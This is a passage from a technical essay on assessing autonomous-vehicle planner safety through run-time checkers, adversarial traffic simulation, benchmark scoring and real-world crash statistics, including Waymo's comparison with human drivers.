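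Swerving lets the car follow a plan for longer before abandoning it. Pek and Althoff assume braking of 4 m/s², sideways acceleration of up to 8 m/s² and reaction times of 0.3 seconds. At 15 m/s, a car with these limits needs 32.6 m to stop for a stationary obstacle but only 18.5 m to move one lane over. The gain disappears in crowded traffic if the next lane is full.

The guarantee rests on a proof by induction. The car starts at a standstill, and staying there is its first fallback. Suppose that in some cycle the car is following a verified trajectory when a new plan arrives. If the new plan passes the check, the car switches to it and its fallback. If the plan fails, the car continues on the old trajectory, including its fallback, which is still safe because the prediction behind it covered everything others could legally do. Either way, the car is following a verified trajectory in the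 next cycle, and the argument repeats. This gives the system recursive feasibility, the property that a safe action now leaves a safe action available at every later step.

The argument breaks at the step where the new plan fails the check and the car relies on the old fallback, because that step assumes the fallback is still as safe as it was when the software computed it. It may no longer be safe if another driver has entered an area that the prediction excluded, if the sensors have just detected a pedestrian they had missed, or if the road is too slippery for the planned braking. The next plan could still pass the check and restore a valid fallback, but if it fails, the car has nothing safe to execute and the proof no longer covers any later cycle.

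Pek and Althoff tested the method in 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In some, they used a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. In one run, this planner accelerated the BMW to about 10 m/s toward a foam car without reacting to the obstacle, and the fallback stopped the BMW just in front of it. In another experiment, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. The BMW avoided collisions in every experiment. This is strong evidence that the checker doesn't depend on the quality of the planner, although the scenes were simple and software simulated the behavior of moving road users.

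They also measured how often the checker would interfere in dense traffic. They recorded four trips on a 17 km route to Munich and afterward ran the checker on the human driver's inputs. On the trip with the most interventions, it rejected 101 of 6,157 inputs (1.6%), equivalent to about 23 seconds of a 23-minute drive.

About half of the rejections were justified. In 26 cases the driver was too close to the car ahead, in 18 the car's estimate of its surroundings was too uncertain, and in three a pedestrian suddenly stepped into the road. Of the 54 false alarms, 33 occurred because the software lacked right-of-way rules and predicted that an oncoming car would turn across the BMW's path. In 14 more, the optimization software failed to find a fallback that existed. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%.

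These figures weaken the common complaint that a strict checker would leave a car unable to move in city traffic, but they do not disprove it. The checker never controlled the car on those trips, so nobody could observe how other drivers would have reacted to the extra braking. A learned planner might also produce more unsafe plans than an experienced driver does.

### Replacing an action or adjusting it

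RSS and the fallback method both replace the planner's action once it becomes unacceptable. Other safety filters change the action by as little as possible. Many of them use a control barrier function h, whose value is negative in unsafe states. The filter permits an action u only if

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The value of h may fall while it is large, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks as h approaches zero. At zero it may not fall at all, so a car that starts in the safe set stays there. Among the permitted actions, the filter picks the one closest to what the planner requested.

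For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, h can be the distance left over after an emergency stop. With a gap d, a speed v and maximum braking B, that is h = d − v²/(2B). Working out the rate of change turns the condition into a limit on acceleration:

acceleration ≤ B(γh/v − 1)

Suppose the car is moving at 10 m/s, the obstacle is 20 m away, B is 4 m/s² and γ is 1 per second. Stopping takes 12.5 m, which leaves 7.5 m to spare, and the upper limit on acceleration is −1 m/s². If the planner requests acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter makes the car brake at 1 m/s² instead. If the planner is already braking at 2 m/s², the filter does nothing. At the same speed but 12.5 m from the obstacle, the limit is −4 m/s², which is full braking. Full braking satisfies the condition whenever h is zero or positive, so in this simple case the car always has a permitted action.

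Finding a suitable h is harder for more complicated scenes. A predictive safety filter avoids part of this difficulty by planning ahead. In each cycle, it searches for sequences of actions that avoid collisions, respect the vehicle's limits and end in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely. It chooses the sequence whose first action is closest to the one the planner requested. The car executes that action and keeps the rest of the sequence as its fallback, so the induction argument is the same as for fallback trajectories.

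Small adjustments usually make the ride smoother. In the example, a filter that could only switch to full braking would brake at 4 m/s² instead of 1 m/s². Braking more gently also lowers the risk of being hit from behind in dense traffic.

A safety filter that makes the smallest possible change to the steering or acceleration can produce a poor maneuver. If a planner starts to pull around a parked van and the next lane turns out to be occupied, a slightly weaker steering command could leave the car straddling the lane line. Braking behind the van changes the plan more but is easier for other drivers to understand. A minimal filter also lets the planner keep the car near the edge of the safe set, where a small measurement error could put it outside. Replacing the plan with a fixed maneuver is easier to audit as well, since a reviewer has to examine only a few maneuvers. For crowded streets,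 a reasonable compromise is to choose the maneuver closest to the original plan from a set of complete, verified ones.

### Checkers paired with learned planners

An early road test of a learned planner used a similar compromise, with weaker checks. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) trained a network on 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. A rule-based layer checked each of the network's trajectories for physical feasibility, traffic violations and likely collisions. If a trajectory failed, the layer generated alternatives, such as keeping a distance or making an emergency stop, and executed the safe one closest to the network's choice.

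In simulation, this layer reduced collisions by 95%, from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles. Near misses fell by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%, but the car lagged well behind the human driver's pace almost 30% more often. The checks caught some characteristic errors, such as cutting corners and treating a bus as car-sized.

The improvement is large partly because the network alone collided once every 11 miles. With the checker, it still collided once every 217 miles, which would be unacceptable on a public road. In more than 150 miles of driving in downtown San Francisco, with safety drivers on board, the checker was in control 7.9% of the time.

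SafetyNet's collision check uses a forecast of what other vehicles will do and doesn't cover everything they could legally do. In one simulated failure, the check accepted a path close to the center line. An oncoming vehicle then changed speed abruptly, and the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance from it. The kind of check Pek and Althoff propose would have had to allow for such a change before accepting the path.

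Other researchers train the checker. *REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines two learned checks and raises an alarm if either detects a problem. One estimates how closely the current scene resembles the planner's training data. The other estimates how likely the chosen trajectory is to cause an at-fault collision or take the car off the road. Both are useful because a planner can fail in a familiar scene or assign high confidence to a bad plan in an unfamiliar one.

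With four learned planners on nuPlan, REDOUBT caught 90.5% of the cases labeled unsafe, compared with 65.7% for the better of two existing methods. However, the label includes every scene of a rare type, even if the planner handled it well. When the collision check was set to catch 95% of at-fault collisions in reactive traffic, it also flagged 58% of the cases without one. If 50 of 1,000 scenes ended in such a collision, the check would flag about 48 of them and about 550 of the other 950.

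A car that braked at every alarm would make very little progress. A learned check of this quality is more useful for selecting scenes for further training, as Wang and colleagues also suggest. It offers no guarantee, and its errors are as hard to predict as the planner's.

Language models make the trust problem worse, because they can give fluent reasons for physically impossible maneuvers. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) has a language model rank three maneuvers, such as "decelerate and follow the lane". The software translates each into a logical formula for what the car must do over the next few seconds. It then computes the set of states the car can reach while satisfying the formula and avoiding other vehicles. If this set becomes empty, the maneuver is impossible or unsafe, and the software moves on to the next. If all three fail, or the model doesn't answer in time, the car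 executes a fallback trajectory.

The software computes a set of states slightly larger than the true one, so the check may find a few states even when the maneuver cannot be performed safely. A separate planner still has to find an actual trajectory, and the guarantee depends on the fallback.

In highway simulations at three levels of difficulty, 73% to 83% of runs finished without a collision when the checker assumed that other cars would keep their speed. With set-based prediction, all 90 runs did, but the cars covered 1% to 12% less distance. Enforcing formal traffic rules as well reduced the distance by a further 16% to 25%, largely because many runs began with the car too close to the one ahead, so it first had to brake. The 90 runs used only ten random starting arrangements for each level, and the simulated drivers followed IDM, so they never did anything the prediction had excluded.

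Safety standards are moving toward the arrangement that Hu and colleagues found in real cars, a learned component with a conventional safety layer underneath. Hess and colleagues cite ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that highlights supervision functions for keeping AI-based systems within defined limits. They add that nobody had yet worked out in detail how particular safety filters meet the requirements of such standards. A developer who wants to rely on a checker in a safety case therefore has to make much of that argument alone.

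### When the checker sees the wrong scene

One serious objection to run-time checking is that the planner and the checker usually share a perception system. If that system misses a cyclist, the planner may choose a path through the cyclist, and the checker will approve it. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view.

A checker's measured success rate may leave out collisions caused by perception errors, so the effect of these errors is easy to underestimate. SafetyNet's simulations replayed scenes as the car's perception system had recorded them. If the system had missed a cyclist, that cyclist was absent from the simulation and no planner could hit them. The 95% reduction in collisions therefore covers only planning errors.

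Hess and colleagues express risk as a product of factors, including how often hazardous behavior occurs and how likely it is that the system cannot control the resulting event. A checker reduces the second factor. If a planner produces a dangerous plan once in 100 hours and the checker stops 95% of them, the car executes one every 2,000 hours. But if a fifth of the dangerous plans result from missed objects, and the checker stops none of those and 95% of the rest, the car executes a dangerous plan about once in 420 hours, and improving the checker further would make little difference.

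Measurement errors are easier to handle than missed objects. If the sensors in the RSS example may overestimate the gap by 1 m and the leader's speed by 1 m/s, raising the required distance from 27.8 m to 30.7 m covers both errors.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues respond by separating perception from planning. Recorded data is a poor test of planning, but developers can test perception on large sets of recorded scenes because what a camera sees depends much less on the planner. They also propose that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect any object. Giving the checker a sensor that the planner doesn't depend on would serve the same purpose, although heavy rain or a low sun may still affect several sensors at once.

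A checker reduces the question of whether a network will drive safely to narrower questions about detection and measurement, which engineers are better able to test. But the car is then only as safe as its perception, and anyone who claims that the checker makes any planner safe has to state that condition.

### When other drivers break the rules

People speed, run red lights and cut in without looking, so a guarantee that assumes lawful behavior does not cover some of the most dangerous moments on the road. Pek and Althoff raise this objection to RSS, since other people may not follow its common-sense rules. Their own guarantee also covers only legal behavior, but their prediction can adjust to a driver who has already broken a rule.

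Every checker has to assume something about how other road users will behave, but designers can decide how much misbehavior to allow for. The more they allow for, the more space the vehicle must leave and the more slowly it must drive. Allowing for moderate speeding or very hard braking is probably worthwhile, but allowing for a car that might suddenly cross from the opposite lane would make most two-lane roads unusable.

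Both groups point out that if a collision happens, investigators can show that someone else broke the rules. That matters for liability but doesn't help the people who are hurt. A better argument for the checker is that it can keep working after its guarantee has failed, if its designers planned for this.

In the cut-in example from the discussion of collision standards, a car moves in 5 m ahead of the ego vehicle, with both travelling at 10 m/s, and brakes at 6 m/s². With the settings used above, the RSS distance at that speed is 15.7 m, so the situation is immediately dangerous, through no fault of the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle responds after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s², the minimum that RSS requires, it hits the other car. If it responds after 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², it stops 2 m behind the other car. The 4 m/s² value is sensible for choosing a following distance,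 because it keeps ordinary driving comfortable, but it should not limit how hard the ego vehicle brakes once another driver has broken the rules.

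## The case for testing in simulated traffic

A simulator can test a planner of any size, because it needs no mathematical description of the network. It supplies the planner's inputs, receives its trajectory, moves the ego vehicle and computes what the other road users do next. In *TrajWAM*, Fang, Kezierbieke and colleagues (2026) ran a planner with about 4.1 billion parameters on all 220 Bench2Drive routes, whereas the tools that verify control networks can handle a few hundred neurons. Simulation also tests the parts around the network, such as the controller and any safety filter, and how they interfere with one another.

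Simulators let teams repeat dangerous scenes easily and without risk of injury. On public roads, a team may wait months for another car to cut in and brake hard in a dense merge. In simulation, it can run that scene thousands of times with a slightly different gap each time. It can also rerun every scene after a software update, which partly answers the objection by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that changing one line of code invalidates earlier test mileage.

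Some useful experiments are possible only in simulation. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) gave several learned planners the true future movements of the ten nearest road users, which barely helped. One planner, DTPP, scored 68 out of 100 on nuPlan with its own forecasts and 64 with perfect ones. In one scene, it avoided a crossing pedestrian when using its own inaccurate forecast but hit the pedestrian when using the correct one. A road test could not have shown that better forecasts would not fix this planner.

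### Where scenarios come from

Many scenarios start as recorded driving. Val14, the usual test set for nuPlan, contains 1,118 recorded scenes, which testers can run with replayed traffic or reactive IDM traffic. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines factors including progress, collisions, time to collision, speeding and comfort. The roads and starting positions are realistic, but most of the scenes are uneventful.

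Distelzweig and colleagues say that a planner can often get through Val14 by following its lane, and their results support this. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that does little else, scores 92 with reactive traffic. In replayed traffic, replacing its constant-speed forecast with the true future raises its score by only one point. Removing the forecast altogether cuts the score from 93 to 41, so the planner does need to account for other traffic, but a constant-speed forecast works almost as well as a perfect one.

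A planner can gain skills that matter in crowded traffic without scoring higher on the Val14 test set. When Distelzweig and colleagues added lane-change trajectories to the candidates that the planner PDM-Closed considers, its Val14 score fell from 92.3 to 91.6, but its score on interPlan, a harder test set, rose from 42 to 64.

The interPlan benchmark consists of nuPlan scenes edited by hand to add rare situations, such as crashed vehicles to steer around, jaywalkers, and lane changes in dense traffic. The interPlan score also depends on lane changes, so part of PDM-Closed's low score probably reflects missed lane changes rather than collisions.

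Hand-edited scenes can also separate planners that score almost the same on Val14. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) presents Flow Planner, a learned planner that turns random noise into a trajectory, and compares it with the similar Diffusion Planner. With reactive traffic, Flow Planner scores 83.3 on Val14 and Diffusion Planner scores 82.8, but in interPlan's dense-traffic scenes they score 67 and 50. The paper also provides a useful check on the scoring by replaying the human driver's own trajectory. The replay scores 94 on Val14 when the other vehicles follow their recordings but only 80 with IDM traffic, well below PDM-Closed, presumably because the simulated cars no longer leave the gaps that the driver used.

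Other teams design scenes from scratch. For *WZPlanner*, Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 76 road work zones in the CARLA simulator, which Bench2Drive also uses. They ran each one in clear weather, fog and a storm, for 228 routes in total. Their best planner scored 68 in clear weather and 62 in storms. Runs of the same layout are not independent, so the 228 routes provide less evidence than 228 different layouts would.

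Random variation produces many more scenes with little effort. A tester sets a range for each quantity, such as a gap of 5 to 30 m and a speed of 5 to 15 m/s, and the computer picks values at random. Most of these scenes are harmless, though, and trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten values for each of eight quantities make 100 million scenes.

In simulated traffic, testers can search directly for dangerous situations. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (Chen, Kung and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets the tester choose a type of crash and the number of seconds until it happens. A neural network picks a nearby car as the attacker and predicts where and at what angle it and the tested car should touch. A conventional planner then computes a smooth path for the attacker to that point. Across five types of crash,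 81% of the attacks led to a collision, compared with 25% for the best of three other methods.

### Attacks that a planner could have avoided

A high collision rate shows that a generator can cause crashes, but some may have been unavoidable. Suppose an ego vehicle is moving at 15 m/s, takes 0.6 seconds to react and can brake at 8 m/s², and another car pulls out and stops across its lane. The ego vehicle needs 23.1 m to stop, 9 m before it brakes and 14.1 m while braking. If the other car appears 15 m ahead and the neighboring lanes are full, every planner will hit it, so the collision is not evidence of a fault in the planner under test. If the car appears 30 m ahead, braking at 5.4 m/s² is enough to avoid it, so a collision would be the planner's failure.

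Whether a planner could have avoided an attack also depends on when the attack became noticeable. A simulated driver that brakes before the other car does anything unusual is using knowledge of the future, so its escape does not prove that a real planner could have avoided the attack.

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds both requirements into its generator. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for describing how measured quantities change over time. One clause in the paper's specification for lead-vehicle braking requires the car in front to start braking 0.8 to 2 seconds into the scene and to brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for a full second. A language model can draft such clauses from a written description. A program then rejects drafts with certain errors, such as letting the ego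 vehicle respond before the attack is noticeable.

Every statement in this logic has a margin, called its robustness, which is positive when the statement is true and negative when it is false. For "the gap is always more than 0.5 m", the robustness is the smallest gap minus 0.5 m. If the gap shrinks from 6 m to 0.8 m, the robustness is 0.3 m. "Always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" takes the maximum. An optimizer can adjust a trajectory until all the margins are positive, and the software can use the same formulas to accept or reject the result.

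The generator starts from a scene, typically five seconds long, in which the ego vehicle drives without trouble. For lead-vehicle braking, it makes the smallest change to the front car's motion that would make the ego vehicle hit it if the ego vehicle carried on as before. It then holds this change, the attack, fixed and accepts the scene only if it finds a response that avoids a collision and stays on the road. The ego vehicle cannot respond until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes noticeable, which for braking means a deceleration above 2 m/s² that lasts 0.4 seconds.

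The order of these steps matters, and so does optimizing the two vehicles separately. When Zeng and colleagues let the optimizer move the attacker as well as the ego vehicle to satisfy the ego vehicle's safety clauses, it usually moved the attacker out of the way, and the share of valid scenarios fell from 71% to 1%.

Separate programs that share no code with the specification check whether each scenario is valid, because a generator that checks its own output can repeat its own mistakes. These programs check that the threat is real and independently calculate when the attack becomes noticeable. They also check that the generated response avoids a collision, and that the attacker stays on the road and clear of everyone else. Of 400 attempts to generate cut-in and lead-vehicle braking scenarios, 284 passed.

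The generated response still has an unfair advantage, because the optimizer is given all of the attacker's future actions. Zeng and colleagues therefore also tested a simple response that brakes in its lane without this information. It avoided a collision in all 284 scenarios and never needed to brake harder than 2 m/s². This is good evidence that the attacks were avoidable, although the same team wrote both the specifications and the checks.

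### What harder braking revealed

The original attacks were mild because the optimizer makes the smallest change that satisfies the specification. In scenes based on nuScenes, a collection of recorded driving, the typical lead-vehicle braking scenario required the ego vehicle to brake at only 0.5 m/s². Zeng and colleagues then specified a harder version, in which the car in front brakes to a standstill and the ego vehicle, by the time it can react, needs more than 4 m/s² of braking to stop behind that car with some room to spare. Just avoiding contact during the scene required less braking, a median of 2 m/s² on nuScenes, so most of these scenarios still did not require extreme maneuvers.

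On 82 scenes from another collection, CommonRoad, Flow Planner's failure rate rose from 14% under the milder attacks to 57% under the harder version, and Diffusion Planner's rose from 9% to 28%. A failure meant an at-fault collision or leaving the drivable area, and almost all failures were collisions with the braking car.

Flow Planner scores higher than Diffusion Planner on both the Val14 and interPlan benchmarks, but it failed twice as often when the car in front braked hard. The comparison on CommonRoad is somewhat biased toward Diffusion Planner, because the scenes start from that planner's own trajectories and the generator drops any scene in which the trajectory already fails. On nuScenes, where a different model supplied the starting scenes, Flow Planner still failed more often, at a rate of 42% compared with 11% for Diffusion Planner. A developer choosing between the two would need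 results for each type of danger, because the planner with the higher overall score could be the wrong choice.

These experiments are weaker evidence about crowded traffic because each scenario has one attacker, and everyone else keeps to their original path. In a dense merge, one driver may brake just as another moves into the only escape lane. Zeng and colleagues tried adding a second vehicle beside the ego vehicle in ten cut-in scenes and obtained one valid scenario. In most of the others, the second vehicle could not get into position in time or the cut-in failed.

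### What a driving score leaves out

CARLA benchmarks usually summarize a planner's performance as a driving score. For route i, the score is

DSᵢ = Rᵢ × Pᵢ

where Rᵢ is the percentage of the route that the car completes and Pᵢ is an infraction penalty. The penalty starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a factor below 1. The overall driving score is the average over all routes.

Very different failures can produce the same score. Suppose hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6. A car that hits a vehicle and then finishes the route scores 60. Another car that drives faultlessly for 60% of the route, then waits at a merge until time runs out, also scores 60 because the unfinished part of the route earns nothing.

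TrajWAM had the highest driving score, 91.5, of the planners that Fang and colleagues compared. It still failed 54 of the 220 routes under a stricter rule, which requires the car to finish without any infraction other than driving too slowly. It reached the destination on 24 of those 54 routes but committed an infraction on the way, and it never arrived on the other 30. The most common problems were leaving the planned route (21 routes), hitting a vehicle (13) and running out of time (12).

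These counts overlap because a single route can have several problems. When Fang and colleagues assigned a single cause to each failed route that reached its destination, they attributed eight failures to vehicle collisions. The other five routes with a collision appear under a different heading, such as a timeout. A table with one outcome per route would therefore understate how often the planner hit something, so measuring that requires the overlapping counts.

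Bench2Drive also reports success separately for five driving skills, which can reveal weaknesses that the overall driving score doesn't show. TrajWAM's driving score was about five points higher than that of an earlier planner, DeepSight, but it did worse at emergency braking, the skill most directly related to avoiding a crash. It succeeded on 65% of the emergency-braking routes, compared with 78% for DeepSight. TrajWAM made up for this in other skills, such as merging, where it succeeded on 75% of routes and DeepSight on 60%.

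The share of routes completed without an infraction is easier to understand than the driving score, but the two measures can rank planners differently. On 211 work-zone routes, one of the planners that Sahu and colleagues built had a higher driving score than an existing planner called SimLingo (64 vs. 59) and fewer collisions (47 vs. 71). But SimLingo completed more routes without an infraction (37% vs. 34%).

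### Why collisions and route timeouts belong together

A planner can reduce its collisions by driving less. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, show how large this effect can be. Their method, CLRE, improves the trajectories of an existing learned planner without retraining it. An optimizer produces several adjusted versions of each trajectory, weighing progress along the route, closeness to the original plan, and closeness to the predicted positions of other road users. A feasibility test then discards any version that would bring the ego vehicle within 5 cm of another road user's predicted position. On 36 Bench2Drive routes, they removed the reward for progress and the feasibility test in turn.

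| Version of CLRE | Routes completed (of 36) | Collisions | Collisions per km | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 22 | 10 | 3.18 | 63.6 |
| Without the progress reward | 15 | 2 | 0.79 | 53.1 |
| Without the feasibility test | 20 | 17 | 5.40 | 58.3 |

The version without the progress reward had by far the fewest collisions, but its average speed fell from 2.4 to 1.6 m/s and it completed seven fewer routes. Hu and colleagues caution that a stalled car may never reach the place where a scenario's danger occurs. A planner can therefore have few collisions simply because it makes little progress.

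Dividing collisions by distance doesn't solve the problem. The figures in the table imply that the version without the progress reward drove about 2.5 km, compared with 3.1 km for the complete method, so it had a fifth of the collisions in four-fifths of the distance. But the danger on these routes is concentrated at particular points, so a car that stops just short of one may have covered most of the route without facing any danger.

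A better denominator would be the number of conflicts the car reached. If the complete version had reached 30 conflicts and the slower version only six, both would have collided in a third of them. Hu and colleagues don't report that number, so nobody can tell from their results whether the slower version handled danger any better.

The effect of the feasibility test is easier to interpret because the car drove almost exactly the same distance with and without it. The car had 17 collisions without the test and 10 with it. A difference in exposure is unlikely to explain this change, but counts this small can differ by chance.

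A planner's driving score can rise even when it completes less of its routes. When Hu and colleagues applied CLRE to another planner, DriveTransformer, on 11 routes, its driving score rose from 39 to 52 and its collisions fell from 20 to 5. But the average share of each route that it completed fell from 85% to 71%, so some of the improvement may come from driving less.

Giving up some progress can still be worthwhile. Zeng and colleagues retrained Diffusion Planner on their generated attacks, using responses that kept at least 1.5 seconds behind the other car. The retrained planner failed on 27% of a set of dangerous test scenarios, compared with 34% after training on the same kind of attack without that requirement. In the undisturbed versions of those scenes, the distance it covered fell by 2.6% of the recorded driver's distance. Most passengers would probably accept that tradeoff, but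 they can judge it only if the developer reports both figures.

For each type of scenario, a test report should show how many routes the car finished and how many it left unfinished, and how many of each involved a collision. If collisions fall while unfinished routes without a collision become more common, the car may be stopping before it reaches the danger. Reviewers shouldn't assume those routes were safe, because a car stopped in a live traffic lane is a hazard to the drivers behind it.

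### Correcting for how rare the danger is

None of these failure rates is a rate for ordinary driving. With CLRE, the planner on which Hu and colleagues mainly tested it still had 5.6 collisions per kilometer over the full 220 routes. Nobody would expect that rate in ordinary traffic, because the benchmark packs a hazard into every short route. To estimate the risk on the road, a tester has to weight each type of scenario by how often it occurs:

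θ = θ₁p₁ + θ₂p₂ + … + θₙpₙ

Here θ is the probability that the planner fails in a scenario chosen at random from real driving, θᵢ is its failure rate in scenarios of type i, and pᵢ is the share of real driving scenarios that are of type i.

Importance sampling uses this idea to measure rare failures efficiently. Suppose the car in front brakes hard in one merge out of 1,000, and the planner collides in 10% of those merges and in no others. The true rate is then one collision in 10,000 merges. A tester who simulated 10,000 ordinary merges would see hard braking about ten times and would have a 37% chance of seeing no collision.

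Instead, the tester can simulate 10,000 merges with hard braking in half of them. About 500 will end in a collision. Hard braking is 500 times as common in these simulations as in reality, so each collision counts as 1/500. The estimate is 500 × (1/500) / 10,000, or one in 10,000, which matches the true rate. Its typical error is about 4%, and ordinary sampling would need roughly five million merges to be as precise.

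Each simulated failure gets a weight equal to its scene's probability in real driving divided by that scene's probability in the test. The estimated failure rate in real driving is the sum of these weights divided by the number of simulations.

The correction is only as accurate as the tester's knowledge of real traffic. If hard braking occurs in one merge out of 200, the true collision rate is five times the estimate, and running more simulations would not reveal the error.

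The method also works best for dangers that the tester already suspects. If one collision had occurred among the 5,000 merges without hard braking, it would have had a weight of about 2, because such merges are half as common in the test as in reality. That one collision would have tripled the estimate, and the tester would have needed many more ordinary merges to find out whether it was a fluke.

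Results from attacks found by a search are even harder to correct, because the tester often doesn't know how likely the search was to produce a particular scene. Flow Planner's 57% failure rate applies to scenes that an optimizer altered until they met a specification. Hard braking in real traffic will involve a different mix of speeds and gaps, so multiplying 57% by the frequency of hard braking would not give a valid collision rate.

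### From finding failures to reducing risk

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that testers do not yet have a sound rule for when to stop running scenarios, or an estimate of the risk that remains when they stop. They also argue that testers cannot assume scenario tests always improve safety more than random driving does, and cannot yet say how far an imperfect simulator distorts the results.

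Finding more failures doesn't necessarily make a car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems by E. Adams, who found that more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", which would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, on average. Fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 100 times as many failures as fixing ten of these bugs. A search that rewards unusual crashes could find many faults that rarely cause failures.

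Rare faults matter in a large fleet. If 10,000 cars drove around the clock, a bug that causes one failure per 5,000 years of driving would cause about two failures a year. When the consequences are equally serious, a developer with limited time should still fix the common faults first, but a list of simulated crashes doesn't show which ones are common.

Zhao and colleagues compare scenario tests with random driving in a simple model, in which a planner has one fault and the developer repairs it as soon as a test exposes it. Scenario tests do better when the fault lies in a type of scenario that is rare on the road but well represented in the tests. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 tests, divided equally among 100 types of scenario. The fault affects 1% of the scenarios of one type, and that type makes up 0.1% of real driving. The 100 tests of that type have a 63% chance of finding the fault.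 If the 10,000 scenarios were instead drawn at random from real driving, only about ten would be of that type, and the chance would be about 10%.

Now suppose that the affected type makes up 10% of real driving. Random driving would include about 1,000 such scenarios and would almost certainly expose the fault. The scenario tests would still have only a 63% chance of exposing it, because 99% of them cover other types. This fault would also cause a hundred times as many failures on the road as the one in the rarer type. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better, which is a good reason to use both.

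Testing every scenario type on a list doesn't establish how much risk remains. Zeng and colleagues generated at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 37 pre-crash types in a US government list. Those 11 types account for 47% of crashes, but four of them had only one valid scenario. The percentages also describe crashes on today's roads, where people do nearly all the driving. A learned planner may rarely drift out of its lane, as inattentive drivers do, but often fail at something people find easy.

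Simulated traffic is well suited to finding faults and comparing versions of a planner. To turn its results into a collision rate, developers need to know how often each simulated situation occurs in the area where the car will operate. Those frequencies change when a city opens a new road or starts roadworks, so developers have to keep measuring them in real traffic.

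## The case for judging by physical driving

Physical driving tests the whole car at once. The cameras are exposed to low sun and dirt, the tires run on real road surfaces, and the planner is limited by the actual speed of its computer. The other drivers are people, who don't follow IDM and sometimes break the law. SafetyNet's simulations could not include a cyclist that the perception system had missed, but on a street the car could hit that cyclist, and the test would record the collision.

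A crash record doesn't need to be checked for realism, because it measures the outcome that the other methods are used to predict. People who hold this view can still use proofs, checkers and simulators to decide whether a car is ready for the road. But if a planner scores well in simulation and then repeatedly hits other cars while changing lanes, they will trust the crash record over the simulation results.

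### How many miles it takes

The main difficulty is that the worst outcomes are rare. In *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted human drivers' crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. Away from freeways, people drove about 222 billion miles and had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

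By the rule of three, a driverless fleet with no fatal crashes would need to drive 3/(2.2 × 10⁻⁸), or about 136 million miles, to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate was below the human rate. The national US rate, which counts deaths instead of vehicles and includes freeways, is a little over one per 100 million miles. Using that rate raises the requirement to nearly 300 million miles.

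One fatal crash, even one in which another vehicle hit a stopped robotaxi, would raise the required distance from 136 million miles to about 215 million. A fleet five times as safe as human drivers would still have a 45% chance of at least one fatal crash in its first 136 million miles. The best road evidence concerns injury crashes because they are far more common and allow a conclusion much sooner.

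The rule also assumes that the same software drives all the miles. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on while its lights were still flashing, because the software classified them as blocking the bus. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses, but it caused this problem only after the release, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle-safety regulator. Miles driven with the earlier software could not have revealed the problem.

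Waymo began replacing that release after eleven weeks. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover about 23 million miles in that time. If it had no fatal crashes, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate would be 13 per 100 million miles, six times the human rate. Reaching 136 million miles would take the same fleet 15 months. Miles driven on earlier versions are still some evidence, since an update leaves most of the car unchanged, but using them requires assuming that the new version is no worse, and only tests of the new version can support that assumption.

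### Waymo's cars and human drivers

Waymo has published the largest comparison with human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Waymo did the analysis itself, using methods its researchers had published in peer-reviewed journals. The crash counts come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and they include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

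The human benchmark starts from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways. Waymo then raises the number of injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts tend to have more crashes per mile.

Chance explains very little of the difference. The published rates imply about 180 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,020 for human drivers. A 95% Poisson interval, a standard margin for counts of rare events, puts the reduction between roughly 79% and 85%. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction is 95%, but that figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, so the interval is wider, from about 85% to 99%.

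These intervals leave out errors in the human benchmark. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot easily estimate the margin of error in the correction for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

In an independent check covering an earlier period, Teoh and colleagues read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless systems. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known brand. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% interval, 60% to 75%).

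| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Injury crashes counted | Any alleged injury | Those a person would probably report to the police |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
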